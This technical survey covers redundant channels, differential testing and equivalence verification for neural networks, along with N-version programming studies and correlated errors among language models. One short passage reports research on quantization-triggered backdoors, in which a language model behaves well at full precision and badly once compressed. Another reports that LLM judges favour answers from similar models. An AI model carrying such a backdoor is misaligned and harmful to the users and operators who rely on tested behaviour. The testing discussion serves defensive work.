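Pairing the best network with a fully connected one reduced undetected errors from 39 to 22. It also stopped the system on 137 images that the best network had classified correctly, about eight needless stops for every error caught. Pairing the best network with the other convolutional network caught 15 errors instead of 17 but caused only 15 needless stops. A difference of two errors is too small to show which pairing catches more, but the ninefold difference in needless stops is clear. A useful second channel therefore has to be accurate as well as different. The fully connected network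 was wrong on 160 images, and these mistakes caused most of the disagreements. Some of them may come from the software's tie-breaking rule, which chose the lower digit whenever two digits tied for that network's top score.

The fully connected network was also wrong on 23 of the 39 images that the best network got wrong, an overlap $\alpha$ of 0.59. If their errors were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be less than one.

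Doran and Reif also trained two identical convolutional networks on separate halves of the 60,000 training images. When they added the two networks' scores and took the highest total, the pair was right on 99.57% of images with the two-bit design, only slightly below the 99.61% for one network trained on all the images. But adding scores always produces an answer, so a disagreement between the networks no longer serves as a warning.

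In another test, Doran and Reif rotated 11 images of the digit 8 that one network had misread. The network read each of them correctly at some angle, and 10 of the 11 at about 340 degrees, which is 20 degrees from upright. This shows that changing the input can correct errors, but Doran and Reif knew the right answer when they looked for a helpful angle. A working system would need an angle fixed in advance, and that rotation might make the network misread some images it had read correctly.

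A single network can also flag doubtful answers by returning "uncertain" when its margin is small. Doran and Reif found that this removed only a few errors while adding more uncertain results. But it takes almost no extra computation, so a second channel is worth comparing with this option as well as with an unchecked network.

### Coverage and certainty

Coverage and certainty measure how much the errors of several models overlap. Coverage is the share of inputs that at least one model gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. For the best convolutional network and its fully connected partner, coverage is 99.77% and certainty is 98.24%. Exactly one network is right on the 1.53% of images that make up the difference, so the comparator always detects a disagreement on those images.

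Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, used these measures on the same digit test. The best of three different learning algorithms got 98.91% of the images right, and the three together had 99.34% coverage. Coverage reached 99.71% in an experiment with different network architectures and 99.58% with altered inputs. In each case, certainty fell as coverage rose. Machida recommends trying altered inputs first because they need no second model.

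Coverage is a poor target by itself, since adding a model can never lower it. A program that guessed digits at random would be right on about a tenth of the images that every other model misread, but it would also disagree with about nine in ten of their correct answers. High coverage means only that at least one channel usually has the right answer, and Machida found that a majority vote of three models does not always beat the best one.

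### Comparing lists of boxes

Two classifiers that recognize digits agree if they output the same digit. An object detector, such as one in a self-driving car, produces a list of rectangles, each with a label such as "car" or "person". Two detectors may return lists of different lengths and draw slightly different rectangles around the same object. The comparator therefore has to match the rectangles that refer to the same object before it can check whether the detectors agree.

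The usual rule is to match boxes that have the same label and overlap enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

$$\text{IoU}(b_1,b_2) = \frac{\text{area}(b_1 \cap b_2)}{\text{area}(b_1 \cup b_2)}$$

If two detectors each draw a 10-by-10-pixel box, and one box lies 3 pixels to the right of the other, the boxes share 70 square pixels and cover 130 in total, so their IoU is 70/130, or 0.54. With a 4-pixel offset, it is 60/140, or 0.43. At the commonly used threshold of 0.5, the first pair counts as one object. The second counts as two objects, each found by only one detector, although both detectors may have found the same pedestrian. A looser threshold would avoid this false disagreement but might merge two people standing close together.

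*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) extends coverage and certainty to lists of detected objects. Scoring whole images is too coarse. Suppose an image contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Neither list is fully correct, so coverage and certainty are both zero for the image. Scoring by object gives a coverage of 2/3 and a certainty of 1/3.

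For an image $x$, let $O(x)$ contain all the real objects and all the false detections by any detector. Let $E_i(x)$ contain the errors of detector $i$, which are the objects it missed and the ones it reported falsely. Over a set of images $S$, the two measures are

$$\text{coverage} = 1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\frac{\left|\bigcap_i E_i(x)\right|}{|O(x)|} \qquad \text{certainty} = 1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\frac{\left|\bigcup_i E_i(x)\right|}{|O(x)|}$$

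The first measure counts only errors that all the detectors share, and the second counts errors that at least one detector makes. An image with no objects and no detections adds nothing to either sum. Both measures require the correct answers, so engineers can use them to choose channels on test data but not to judge a disagreement between channels on the road.

Nagao and Machida tested five cameras and five detection models in a driving simulator, with 2,000 images from each camera.

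| System | Coverage | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one camera | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| One model, five cameras | 0.903 | 0.687 |
| Five models, one camera | 0.956 | 0.628 |

Different models covered more errors than different cameras did, probably in part because of the matching rule. Nagao and Machida scored every camera's detections against the objects' positions in the central camera's image, although the other cameras were up to 0.6 metres to either side. If the cameras point the same way, an offset of 0.6 metres shifts a car 1.8 metres wide by a third of its width in the image, at any distance. Even a perfectly drawn box then has an IoU of 0.5 with the central camera's box. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, an offset of 0.3 metres gives an IoU of 0.25, which counts as a miss. A fairer comparison would first convert the detections to positions on the road.

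Nagao and Machida also tried all 21 pairs from a pool of seven models. Pairs with different architectures generally had the highest coverage, led by FCOS and SSD at 0.929. Two versions of the YOLO detector, which have similar designs, reached only 0.845. Despite its high coverage, the FCOS–SSD pair scored lower than FCOS alone on mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1 for detectors. FCOS scored 0.570, while the pair scored 0.551 when the system kept every detection and 0.445 when it kept only those that both models made.

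False detections can also inflate the new coverage measure. Suppose an image contains two objects and two detectors both miss the same one, so coverage is 1/2. A third detector also misses that object and reports two objects that don't exist. $O(x)$ now has four members and the detectors still share only one error, so coverage rises to 3/4 even though the third detector found no real object that the others had missed.

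Nagao and Machida think the ideal is high coverage with fairly low certainty, because high certainty can mean the models are too similar to help one another. But low certainty also means more disagreements, so if two systems have equal coverage, the one with higher certainty would normally be easier to use. Their results come from a single simulated town, and they have not yet tested the measures on real road images.

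### Diversity in cars and aircraft

Aircraft designers adopted diverse channels before machine learning became common. Avizienis cites the flight control computers of the Boeing 737-300 and Airbus airliners as systems with diverse hardware and software. According to deVadoss and Artzt, the Space Shuttle ran four redundant computers that could outvote a faulty one, with a fifth, independent computer as a backup. In all these cases, people wrote the programs from specifications that engineers could inspect.

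*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes on safety assurance for autonomous cars, treats diversity as fundamental in complex systems. It cites the North American power blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones because they were not diverse. The notes apply the principle not only to the channels but also to the organisations that develop and assess them, the software tools and the testing methods. A learned component can serve as a "sensor" within a safety channel, while other parts of the channel check or limit its output.

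Doran and Reif are more doubtful that established methods apply to trained networks. Engineers normally use redundancy for parts they understand, such as temperature sensors or carefully checked programs. They cannot say precisely which inputs a trained network will handle correctly, so they cannot easily show that a second network works where the first one fails. In functional safety, the discipline of keeping equipment from causing harm when it malfunctions, a confident wrong classification is a dangerous failure, and the networks in these experiments could not output "don't know". A system can treat disagreement between the channels as a "don't know", but this misses errors that the channels share.

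### The price of a second channel

The extra computation depends on the partner. In the digit experiments, the fully connected network took 8 microseconds per image, the one-bit convolutional network 328 and the best network 1,161. Adding the fully connected network to the best one increased total computation by less than 1%, while adding the one-bit network increased it by 28%. However, the fully connected network caused far more needless stops, which reduced availability.

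When the channels run in parallel on separate hardware, the comparator still has to wait for the slowest. deVadoss and Artzt note that the channels must also receive the same input and may have to pause until they agree before moving to the next input. Otherwise, a moving object could appear in different places because one channel was working on a later image. Their proposal needs four channels to tolerate one that fails arbitrarily or maliciously. Makino, Phung-Duc and Machida (2021), in *A Queueing Analysis of Multi-model Multi-input Machine Learning Systems*, study how such designs affect performance as well as reliability. Developers also have to train, test and update every version, which Machida says is often very expensive.

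Needless stops can be a bigger problem than the computing required. Suppose a car checks 10 images per second and its channels disagree on 0.30% of them, the lowest rate in the digit experiments. That makes 108 disagreements an hour. At 1.54%, the rate for the best network and its fully connected partner, there would be about 550. The rates on road scenes may differ, and disagreements would come in clusters because successive images resemble each other. Even so, a car could not brake hard at every mismatch. Frequent alarms may be acceptable in an industrial machine that can stop safely, but an aircraft in flight has to keep some channel in control while the disagreement lasts.

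## The case for searching for a disagreement or proving there is none

A comparator can detect a disagreement only when the channels receive an input on which they differ. If such inputs are rare, the first may not arrive until long after the system is deployed. Some researchers therefore want testers to search for these inputs before deployment, or to prove that a given range of inputs contains none.

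Ordinary test sets reveal few disagreements. In *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared the image classifier ResNet-20 with a copy that had 8-bit weights. Both classified 91.20% of 10,000 small photographs correctly, and they gave different labels to only 62 of the 10,000. Two networks that read digits disagreed with their compressed copies on 9 and 5 images out of 10,000.

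Two models can show zero disagreements in a test and still disagree on many other inputs. If they match on 10,000 test inputs, the formula used earlier for rare faults gives 95% confidence that they differ on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs. A copy that labels a million images a day could still differ from the original on almost 300 of them. This limit applies only to inputs like the ones in the test, so a test on daylight photographs sets no limit for photographs taken at night.

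### Changing an input until the models disagree

Differential testing starts with a seed, an input to which both models give the same answer. A program alters the seed slightly, runs both models on the result and compares their outputs. If the answers now differ, the program has found a disagreement. Otherwise it scores how far apart the outputs are, keeps the altered input if the score is the highest so far, and tries another change. Nobody has to label the inputs, because the program checks the models against each other. Software engineers had earlier used the same idea to find bugs in compilers.

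Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied it to neural networks. Their tool needs access to the networks' weights, from which it computes how each output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Suppose two models both give an image the label $c$. The tool repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises

$$F_1(x)_c - \lambda F_2(x)_c$$

where $F_i(x)_c$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to the label and $\lambda$ sets how hard to push the second model away from it. A further term rewards images that activate neurons which earlier images left inactive, so that the tool does not keep finding the same fault. Users can restrict it to realistic changes, such as different lighting.

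Pei and colleagues tested 15 models in five fields, including steering and malware detection. On a laptop, their tool took less than a second on average to produce an input on which the models disagreed. One steering network correctly turned left when shown a picture of a road, but turned right, into the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker version.

Those models came from separate designs or training runs and differed a good deal. Compressed copies are harder to test because they stay close to their originals, and because the software that runs them on phones usually returns only the final output, so a tester cannot calculate which pixels to change. The tool DiffChaser works from the outputs alone. It keeps a pool of altered images, recombines them over many generations and favours those on which a model's leading labels are nearly tied. As Tian and colleagues point out, a near-tie in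 one model does not mean the other model differs there, and DiffChaser often needs thousands of attempts.

Their own tool, DFLARE, alters one image at a time by blurring it, adding noise or changing random pixels. It prefers the kinds of change that have raised the score before. As long as the two models agree on the label, the score is

$$H(x) = \frac{|p_f(x)-p_g(x)|}{0.001} + O(x)$$

where $p_f$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to that label. $O(x)$ is 1 if the pair of outputs is unlike any the tool has seen so far, and 0 if not. If the original gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 and the copy gives it 0.88, the first term is 20. If blurring the image changes these to 0.86 and 0.79, the term rises to 70, and the search continues from the blurred image.

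Tian and colleagues tried DFLARE on 21 pairs of models, each an original and a copy made by quantization, pruning or distillation. For every seed image, DFLARE found an altered image that the two models classified differently. This took an average of half a second and 25 queries, each of which runs one image through both models. The ResNet-20 pair, which had differed on only 62 of 10,000 test images, took about 30 queries. DiffChaser, another search tool, succeeded with only 12–21% of seeds on three large models for photographs, with three minutes allowed per seed.

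A success rate of 100% doesn't show how often users would encounter a disagreement. Enough blur and noise will move almost any image to the border between two labels, and two different models rarely have that border in exactly the same place. The number of queries needed to find a disagreement is more informative. For the VGG-16 classifier, the search took 26 queries with the quantized copy and 6 with the distilled student. By this measure the quantized copy was closer to the original, although the student's accuracy (87.59%) was closer to the original's (87.48%) than the quantized copy's was (87.06%).

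Somebody also has to look at the images to judge how much each disagreement matters. In one example, the original model recognised a great white shark and the compressed copy labelled it a marimba, which is plainly an error by the copy. A disagreement matters much less if the image is so distorted that no person could identify it.

Images designed to fool a single model are a poor substitute for searching directly for inputs on which two models disagree. When Tian and colleagues created 10,000 such images for each of three pairs of digit-reading models, an average of only about 19 per pair caused the two models to disagree.

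### When the search finds nothing

Pei and colleagues tested how similar two networks have to be before their search for disagreements fails. They trained variants of a small digit-reading network on sets of 60,000 images, varying how many images differed between the sets. The search took an average of 257 steps to find a disagreement when 10,000 images differed, and 616 when 100 differed. When only one image differed, it found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

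The search is therefore most likely to fail when the two models are already very similar, as a good compressed copy and its original usually are. A failed search may mean that the models agree on all nearby inputs, or only that the program stopped too soon or tried the wrong kinds of change. Pei and colleagues do not claim that their tool can guarantee anything about a network. The tool also cannot find a mistake that all the models share.

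### Searching in language models and their software

A search on language models has to change the prompt's words or tokens, because text cannot be blurred like an image. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a search for a single model running at two numerical precisions. The program alters part of the prompt until an automatic check gives different verdicts on the two versions' answers. It concentrates on prompts near the border between two verdicts, where a slight rounding difference can decide the outcome. It then looks for the layers most responsible for the disagreement. Comparing verdicts avoids counting two harmless wordings of the same answer as a disagreement.

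Without such a check, the search needs another score. Pape and colleagues recorded the position of the first token where each engine's answer differed from the reference engine's, with a later position meaning the answers were more alike. A search could keep the prompts that make the answers differ earlier, though many of these would probably just produce a near-tie between the top choices for an early word.

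Faults in the engine can depend on the traffic as well as on a single prompt. The tool in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) therefore alters whole sequences of requests, including how many arrive at once, how long the prompts are and how many different adapters (small add-ons that fit a model to a task) they use. It found a sequence of ordinary requests that crashes a fresh SGLang server in about ten seconds.

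A tester can notice a crash without a second model, but many engine bugs don't cause crashes. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined 929 bugs in five engines. According to the summary in *Beyond Microservices* (2026), more than 35% had other symptoms, such as wrong outputs or a program that hangs. *Beyond Microservices* also cites an analysis of two popular programs for running language models, which found that existing tests had missed most of the bugs. To catch wrong outputs, a tester could send the same altered traffic to two engines and compare the answers. The engines would need repeatable arithmetic, or at least a known level of noise, because changing the traffic also changes the rounding.

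### Bounding the difference over a whole region

Equivalence verification tries to cover every input in a region at once. The region might be all the images whose pixels are each within 3 grey levels of a given photograph. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, distinguish two properties that a tester might want to prove. For a reference $f$, a copy $f'$ and a region $X$, they are

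$$\text{agreement within a tolerance: } |f(x)-f'(x)| < \varepsilon \text{ for all } x \in X$$

$$\text{agreement on the top class: } \arg\max_i f_i(x) = \arg\max_i f'_i(x) \text{ for all } x \in X$$

Neither property implies the other. As with top tokens, a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly tied options, while a much larger change can leave a clear winner in first place.

A region usually contains too many inputs to try one by one, so verifiers calculate with ranges. For example, a one-neuron network might compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the copy's weight is 1% too large, it computes $\text{ReLU}(1.01x)$. For $x$ from −1 to 1, the original's output lies between 0 and 1 and the copy's between 0 and 1.01.

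Subtracting one network's output range from the other's gives a correct but almost useless bound on their difference, because it ignores that both networks receive the same $x$. The copy's lowest value minus the original's highest is −1, and the copy's highest minus the original's lowest is 1.01, so the difference lies between −1 and 1.01. But the copy reaches its highest value at $x = 1$, where the original is also at its highest, not its lowest.

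A differential verifier tracks the difference itself, which is $0.01x$ before the ReLU. After the ReLU, both outputs are zero when $x$ is negative, and the difference is still $0.01x$ when $x$ is positive. The difference therefore lies between 0 and 0.01.

The same approach carries the difference into the next layer. If $h$ and $h'$ are the outputs of the first layer and $w$ and $w'$ the next weights, then

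$$w'h' - wh = w'(h'-h) + (w'-w)h$$

With weights of 2 in the original and 2.02 in the copy, the new difference is between 0 and 2.02 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1, or 0.0402. Subtracting separate ranges would give −2 to 2.0402. The method works well only if the two networks have similar weights, so it suits compressed copies better than channels that separate teams built.

The older approach, which relies on verifiers designed for single networks, can fail even when the two networks being compared are identical. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) used two leading verifiers of this kind to try to prove that a network was equivalent to itself. One could not do it however long it ran, and the other ran out of time after several hours, whereas ReluDiff took less than a second.

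In larger networks, the bounds still loosen from layer to layer, because the verifier has to approximate whenever a neuron's input could be either positive or negative. If the final bound is wider than the tolerance, ReluDiff runs the networks on a few actual inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the region in two along the input variable most likely to tighten the bound, then checks each half. It stops when it has a proof or a counterexample, or when time runs out.

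### Network sizes and running times

Paulsen and colleagues compared 49 small networks with copies whose weights they had cut from 32 bits to 16. Their tool ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 statements about them, and no older tool proved more than 413. Most of the networks came from ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, and have 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons each. For one flight situation, ReluDiff completed the proofs for 42 networks in under a minute, while ReluVal, one of the older tools, completed 34 in about six hours. ReluVal divided the regions into more than 66 million pieces, compared with 66,000 for ReluDiff.

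The largest network classified digits and had 4,096 hidden neurons. Paulsen and colleagues let every pixel of an image vary by up to 3 grey levels out of 255 and tried to prove that the scores for each digit, which typically run from −10 to 10, would differ by less than 1. ReluDiff proved this for 22 of 100 images, with a limit of 30 minutes per image.

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) made the method up to 1,000 times faster on the same networks. It replaces fixed numerical bounds with bounds that slope with the neuron's input, so some of the errors cancel in later layers. For the flight situation above, with a tolerance five times stricter, it proved all 42 cases in 3.8 seconds, while an improved ReluDiff left five unproved after 30 minutes each. On the large digit network, NeuroDiff could handle changes of up to 6 grey levels, while the improved ReluDiff began to have difficulty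 at 4. Even 6 levels is a small region, since each pixel can take at most 13 of its 256 possible values.

Teuber and colleagues tested their tool, VeryDiff, on aircraft and digit networks and their pruned copies, some of them retrained after pruning. On cases that both VeryDiff and NeuroDiff solved, VeryDiff's median speedup was 43 times for the aircraft networks and 4.5 times for the digit networks. In a separate comparison on the digit networks, VeryDiff proved 352 cases, twice as many as α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for single networks. But α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples, compared with VeryDiff's 62, probably because it also includes methods for attacking networks. Testers would therefore benefit from running a good counterexample search alongside the proof tool.

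*MUC-G4* (2025) saves work by reusing parts of the original network's proof for its compressed copies. This helps more with quantized copies than with pruned ones, since rounding the weights mostly leaves the same neurons active. According to the paper, the overall speed may not be satisfactory.

Teuber and colleagues proved that checking whether two ReLU networks agree on the top class is coNP-complete, as others had shown for agreement within a tolerance. Even with faster tools, the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case.

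### Proving agreement on the top class

Users of a classifier usually care more about the label than about the exact scores. Tracking the difference slowed down proofs of agreement on the label, although Teuber and colleagues had expected it to help there too.

For example, suppose a verifier has shown that the copy's lead of "cat" over "dog" is never more than 0.5 below the original's. If the original's lead on an image is only 0.2, the copy might still label it "dog". A proof of agreement has to cover every image that the original labels "cat", including those where its lead is close to zero, so the bound of 0.5 isn't enough. If the original's lead on those images were always at least 2.2, the copy's would be at least 1.7, which would complete the proof.

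Teuber and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker property. The copy has to agree only where the reference gives its top class a probability of at least $\delta$. In that case, the reference's top logit exceeds every other by at least

$$\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which is about 2.2 for $\delta = 0.9$. On networks that classify particle jets for CERN's collider, VeryDiff certified 77 cases of this property and α,β-CROWN 18. The regions could also be much larger than the surroundings of a single image.

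The weaker property leaves out the inputs on which the reference is unsure. The earlier results on margins showed that compression changes answers most often on these inputs, so the guarantee is missing where users need it most. Because the guarantee depends on the reference's confidence, someone who has only the copy also cannot tell whether it covers a particular input.

### Guarantees for most inputs

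A copy and its original usually disagree on the top class somewhere in a large region, so agreement over the whole region cannot be proved. Teuber and colleagues note that pruning always changes a network's behaviour somewhere. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) therefore certifies that the difference between the two networks stays within the tolerance on at least a stated share of the region. If one copy exceeds the tolerance on 0.5% of inputs and another on 10%, an all-or-nothing proof fails for both, while SimCert can in principle tell them apart. SimCert also handles copies from which pruning has removed whole neurons, by putting a dummy neuron that outputs zero in each gap so that the two networks' layers line up again.

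A certified share can be far below the real one. In an example by Li and colleagues, $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the difference lies somewhere between $0.09x - 0.45$ and $0.03x + 0.40$. Hoeffding's inequality, which earlier verifiers of this kind relied on, guarantees that the difference stays within 0.5 for at least 13.9% of inputs. Li and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, which takes the spread of the values into account and guarantees 23.6%. The lower limit falls below −0.5 only when $x$ is below about −0.56, so the true share is at least 78%. A low certified share can therefore come from a loose inequality as well as from a poor copy. Calculating the share directly is easy with one input variable but much harder with hundreds.

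Random sampling can support a similar claim with little computation. If the models agree within the tolerance on all of 3,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from the region, the tester can be 95% confident that they do so on at least 99.9% of it. A proof removes the remaining doubt, which may matter a great deal in an aircraft. Both methods measure the share of the region by volume, but the inputs that users send may cluster in the part where the models differ.

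### Why the proofs don't extend to language models

The digit network with 4,096 hidden neurons has about 4 million weights. A language model with 8 billion parameters is 2,000 times larger and contains operations, such as attention, that ReluDiff and its successors do not handle. Text also has no obvious counterpart to a change of 3 grey levels, since replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a prompt. Trying every prompt is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ prompts of ten tokens.

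*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) works on a much smaller scale. It takes a small circuit from a transformer and uses a solver to search a chosen set of inputs for one on which the circuit and a short symbolic program differ. A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once. If such an input exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample; otherwise, the circuit and the program are equivalent on that set.

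These proofs apply to exact arithmetic, not to the rounded arithmetic of the software that runs the model. The paper adds direct tests of that software to guard against a mismatch between the two. Without them, a compiler bug or a defective processor could go undetected despite a correct proof, because the mathematical description that the solver checks includes neither.

### Testing the deployed version

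Testers can also examine the wrong version of a model. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. Operators therefore have to test the compressed weights they deploy, in the engine and with the settings that users will get. A safety test of the original does not cover the copy, nor does a test of one 4-bit copy cover another made by a different method.

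A search that needs only a model's outputs suits this purpose because the tester can run it on the phone or server where the copy will be used. If the operator later changes the compression method or the engine, the tester must repeat the tests, because the earlier results no longer apply to what users receive.

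## Whether agreement shows that an answer is right

A search or a proof can establish that two models agree, but whether their agreement makes an answer more likely to be right depends on how often both make the same mistake. Supporters of redundancy long assumed that channels built by separate teams would fail independently. The best-known test of this assumption used programs written by students.

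### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students to write the same program without discussing it. Nine were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program, for an imaginary missile defence system, read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

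Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs for each input with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. On average, a program failed about 700 times.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program, which had 936 failures in all, failed on every one of those 323. By chance, the two programs would have shared about 0.3 failures.

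Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in a computer's rounded arithmetic. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, looked for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Two programs with this fault failed on 231 and 37 inputs because the rest of their code differed, but all 37 were among the 231. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. About half of the 45 faults they found involved more than one program.

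Voting still reduced failures. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed about 37 times in a million tests, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million tests.

### The dispute that followed

Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not followed the method properly. They called the student programmers' process casual, the problem too small and the acceptance tests too few. They also cited their own study, in which teams wrote six flight-control programs in six languages. Only one pair was identical among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance.

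About five years after their first results, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They could find no report of how often the six programs had failed together. They added that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

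Testing after acceptance uncovered five more faults in the six programs, including another identical pair. Five faults are too few to establish a rate, but they are consistent with the possibility that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves common ones, because test writers may overlook the same cases as the programmers.

The strongest evidence against the critics came from a group at NASA that included one of them. The group analysed 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

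Another objection, which matters more for a comparator, is that Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure even when the programs' wrong outputs differed, a difference that a comparator would detect. They replied that a system left without an answer has also failed, and that voting on each output separately gave identical results. Their reply is right for an aircraft in flight, but if a machine can stop safely, two different wrong answers are much less dangerous than two matching ones.

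Knight and Leveson doubted that separately written programs could be shown to reach the reliability required of critical aircraft systems, which in practice is no more than one failure in a billion hours. They did not conclude that such programs are useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at that level of reliability. Testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years, to confirm such a rate directly with 95% confidence.

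### Why separately built channels fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained joint failures without assuming that the teams influence one another. Let $d(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$. This is the input's difficulty. Two versions chosen separately fail independently on that particular input, so both fail with probability $d(x)^2$. Averaging over all the inputs that the system will meet gives

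$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[d^2] = \left(E[d]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(d)$$

When separate teams build two versions, the probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the square of the mean failure probability plus the variance of that probability across inputs. If failures were independent, it would be the squared mean alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so keeping the teams apart cannot make failures independent when some inputs are harder than others.

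Suppose one input in ten is hard, with a difficulty of 0.5, and no version fails on the rest. The average version is wrong 5% of the time. Two versions are both wrong on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, of inputs, ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent. If one version fails, the other has a 50% chance of failing too, because the first failure shows that the input is hard.

The published counts for the missile programs imply that two randomly chosen programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. The squared mean accounts for only 0.5 of these, and the variance for the other 12.5.

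Voting can increase the failure rate on the hardest inputs. If an input's difficulty is 0.6, a single version fails on it 60% of the time, but a majority vote of three versions fails 65% of the time, because the faulty versions often outvote the sound one.

Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extends the model to versions built by different methods. If method A gives input $x$ a difficulty of $d_A(x)$ and method B gives it $d_B(x)$, then

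$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[d_A]\,E[d_B] + \text{Cov}(d_A, d_B)$$

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. Suppose methods A and B each have a difficulty of 0.5 on a different tenth of the inputs and zero on the rest. Each version is still wrong 5% of the time, but a version from A and one from B never fail together, whereas two independent versions would both fail on 0.25% of inputs.

Even with a positive covariance, mixing methods has an advantage. Since $(d_A - d_B)^2$ is never negative,

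$$E[d_A d_B] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E[d_A^2] + E[d_B^2]\right)$$

A pair with one version from method A and one from method B is no worse than the average of two A versions and two B versions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* therefore describes Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case. But if A is a much better method than B, two A versions may still be better than a mixed pair.

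A designer who wants a negative covariance has to find methods that tend to fail on different inputs. Engineers cannot tell this from the methods' names, so they have to measure which inputs each version gets wrong, and this requires a large set of inputs with known answers.

### What shared errors cost

The correlation between two channels' errors, $\rho$, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the channels always fail together. If each channel is wrong with probability $p$, then

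$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p$ = 0.05 and $\rho$ = 0.5, the probability that both channels are wrong is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%. The table compares this pair with an independent one, assuming that when both channels are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0.25% | 2.6% |
| Exactly one wrong | 9.5% | 4.75% |
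| Wrong, given that the channels agree | 0.28% | 2.8% |

When the channels in the correlated pair agree, the chance of an error falls only from 5% to 2.8%, whereas with independent errors it would fall to 0.28%. But an operator who didn't know the right answers might well prefer the correlated pair, because it raises half as many alarms.

The comparator still catches the part of the 2.6% where the two models give different wrong answers, so how often they choose the same wrong answer also matters.

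### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's data, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

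Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA. In simplified form, it is

$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

The expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were unrelated. Two models that each score 80% on four-option questions would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, the measure is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. The full version also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

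Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours answers from models similar to itself. Such a judge is effectively a second channel, and it seems likely to approve the mistakes it would have made.

Part of the trend among strong models may come from faulty answer keys in the tests. As models improve, questions with a wrong key make up a growing share of their apparent errors, and two models that both answer such a question correctly are counted as sharing a mistake. Checking the key by hand wherever several strong models agree on a different answer would show how large this effect is.

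### Programs written by AI

Until recently, writing several versions of a program cost several times as much as writing one, so the method was used mostly in safety-critical work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap, and that people have begun to experiment with them again.

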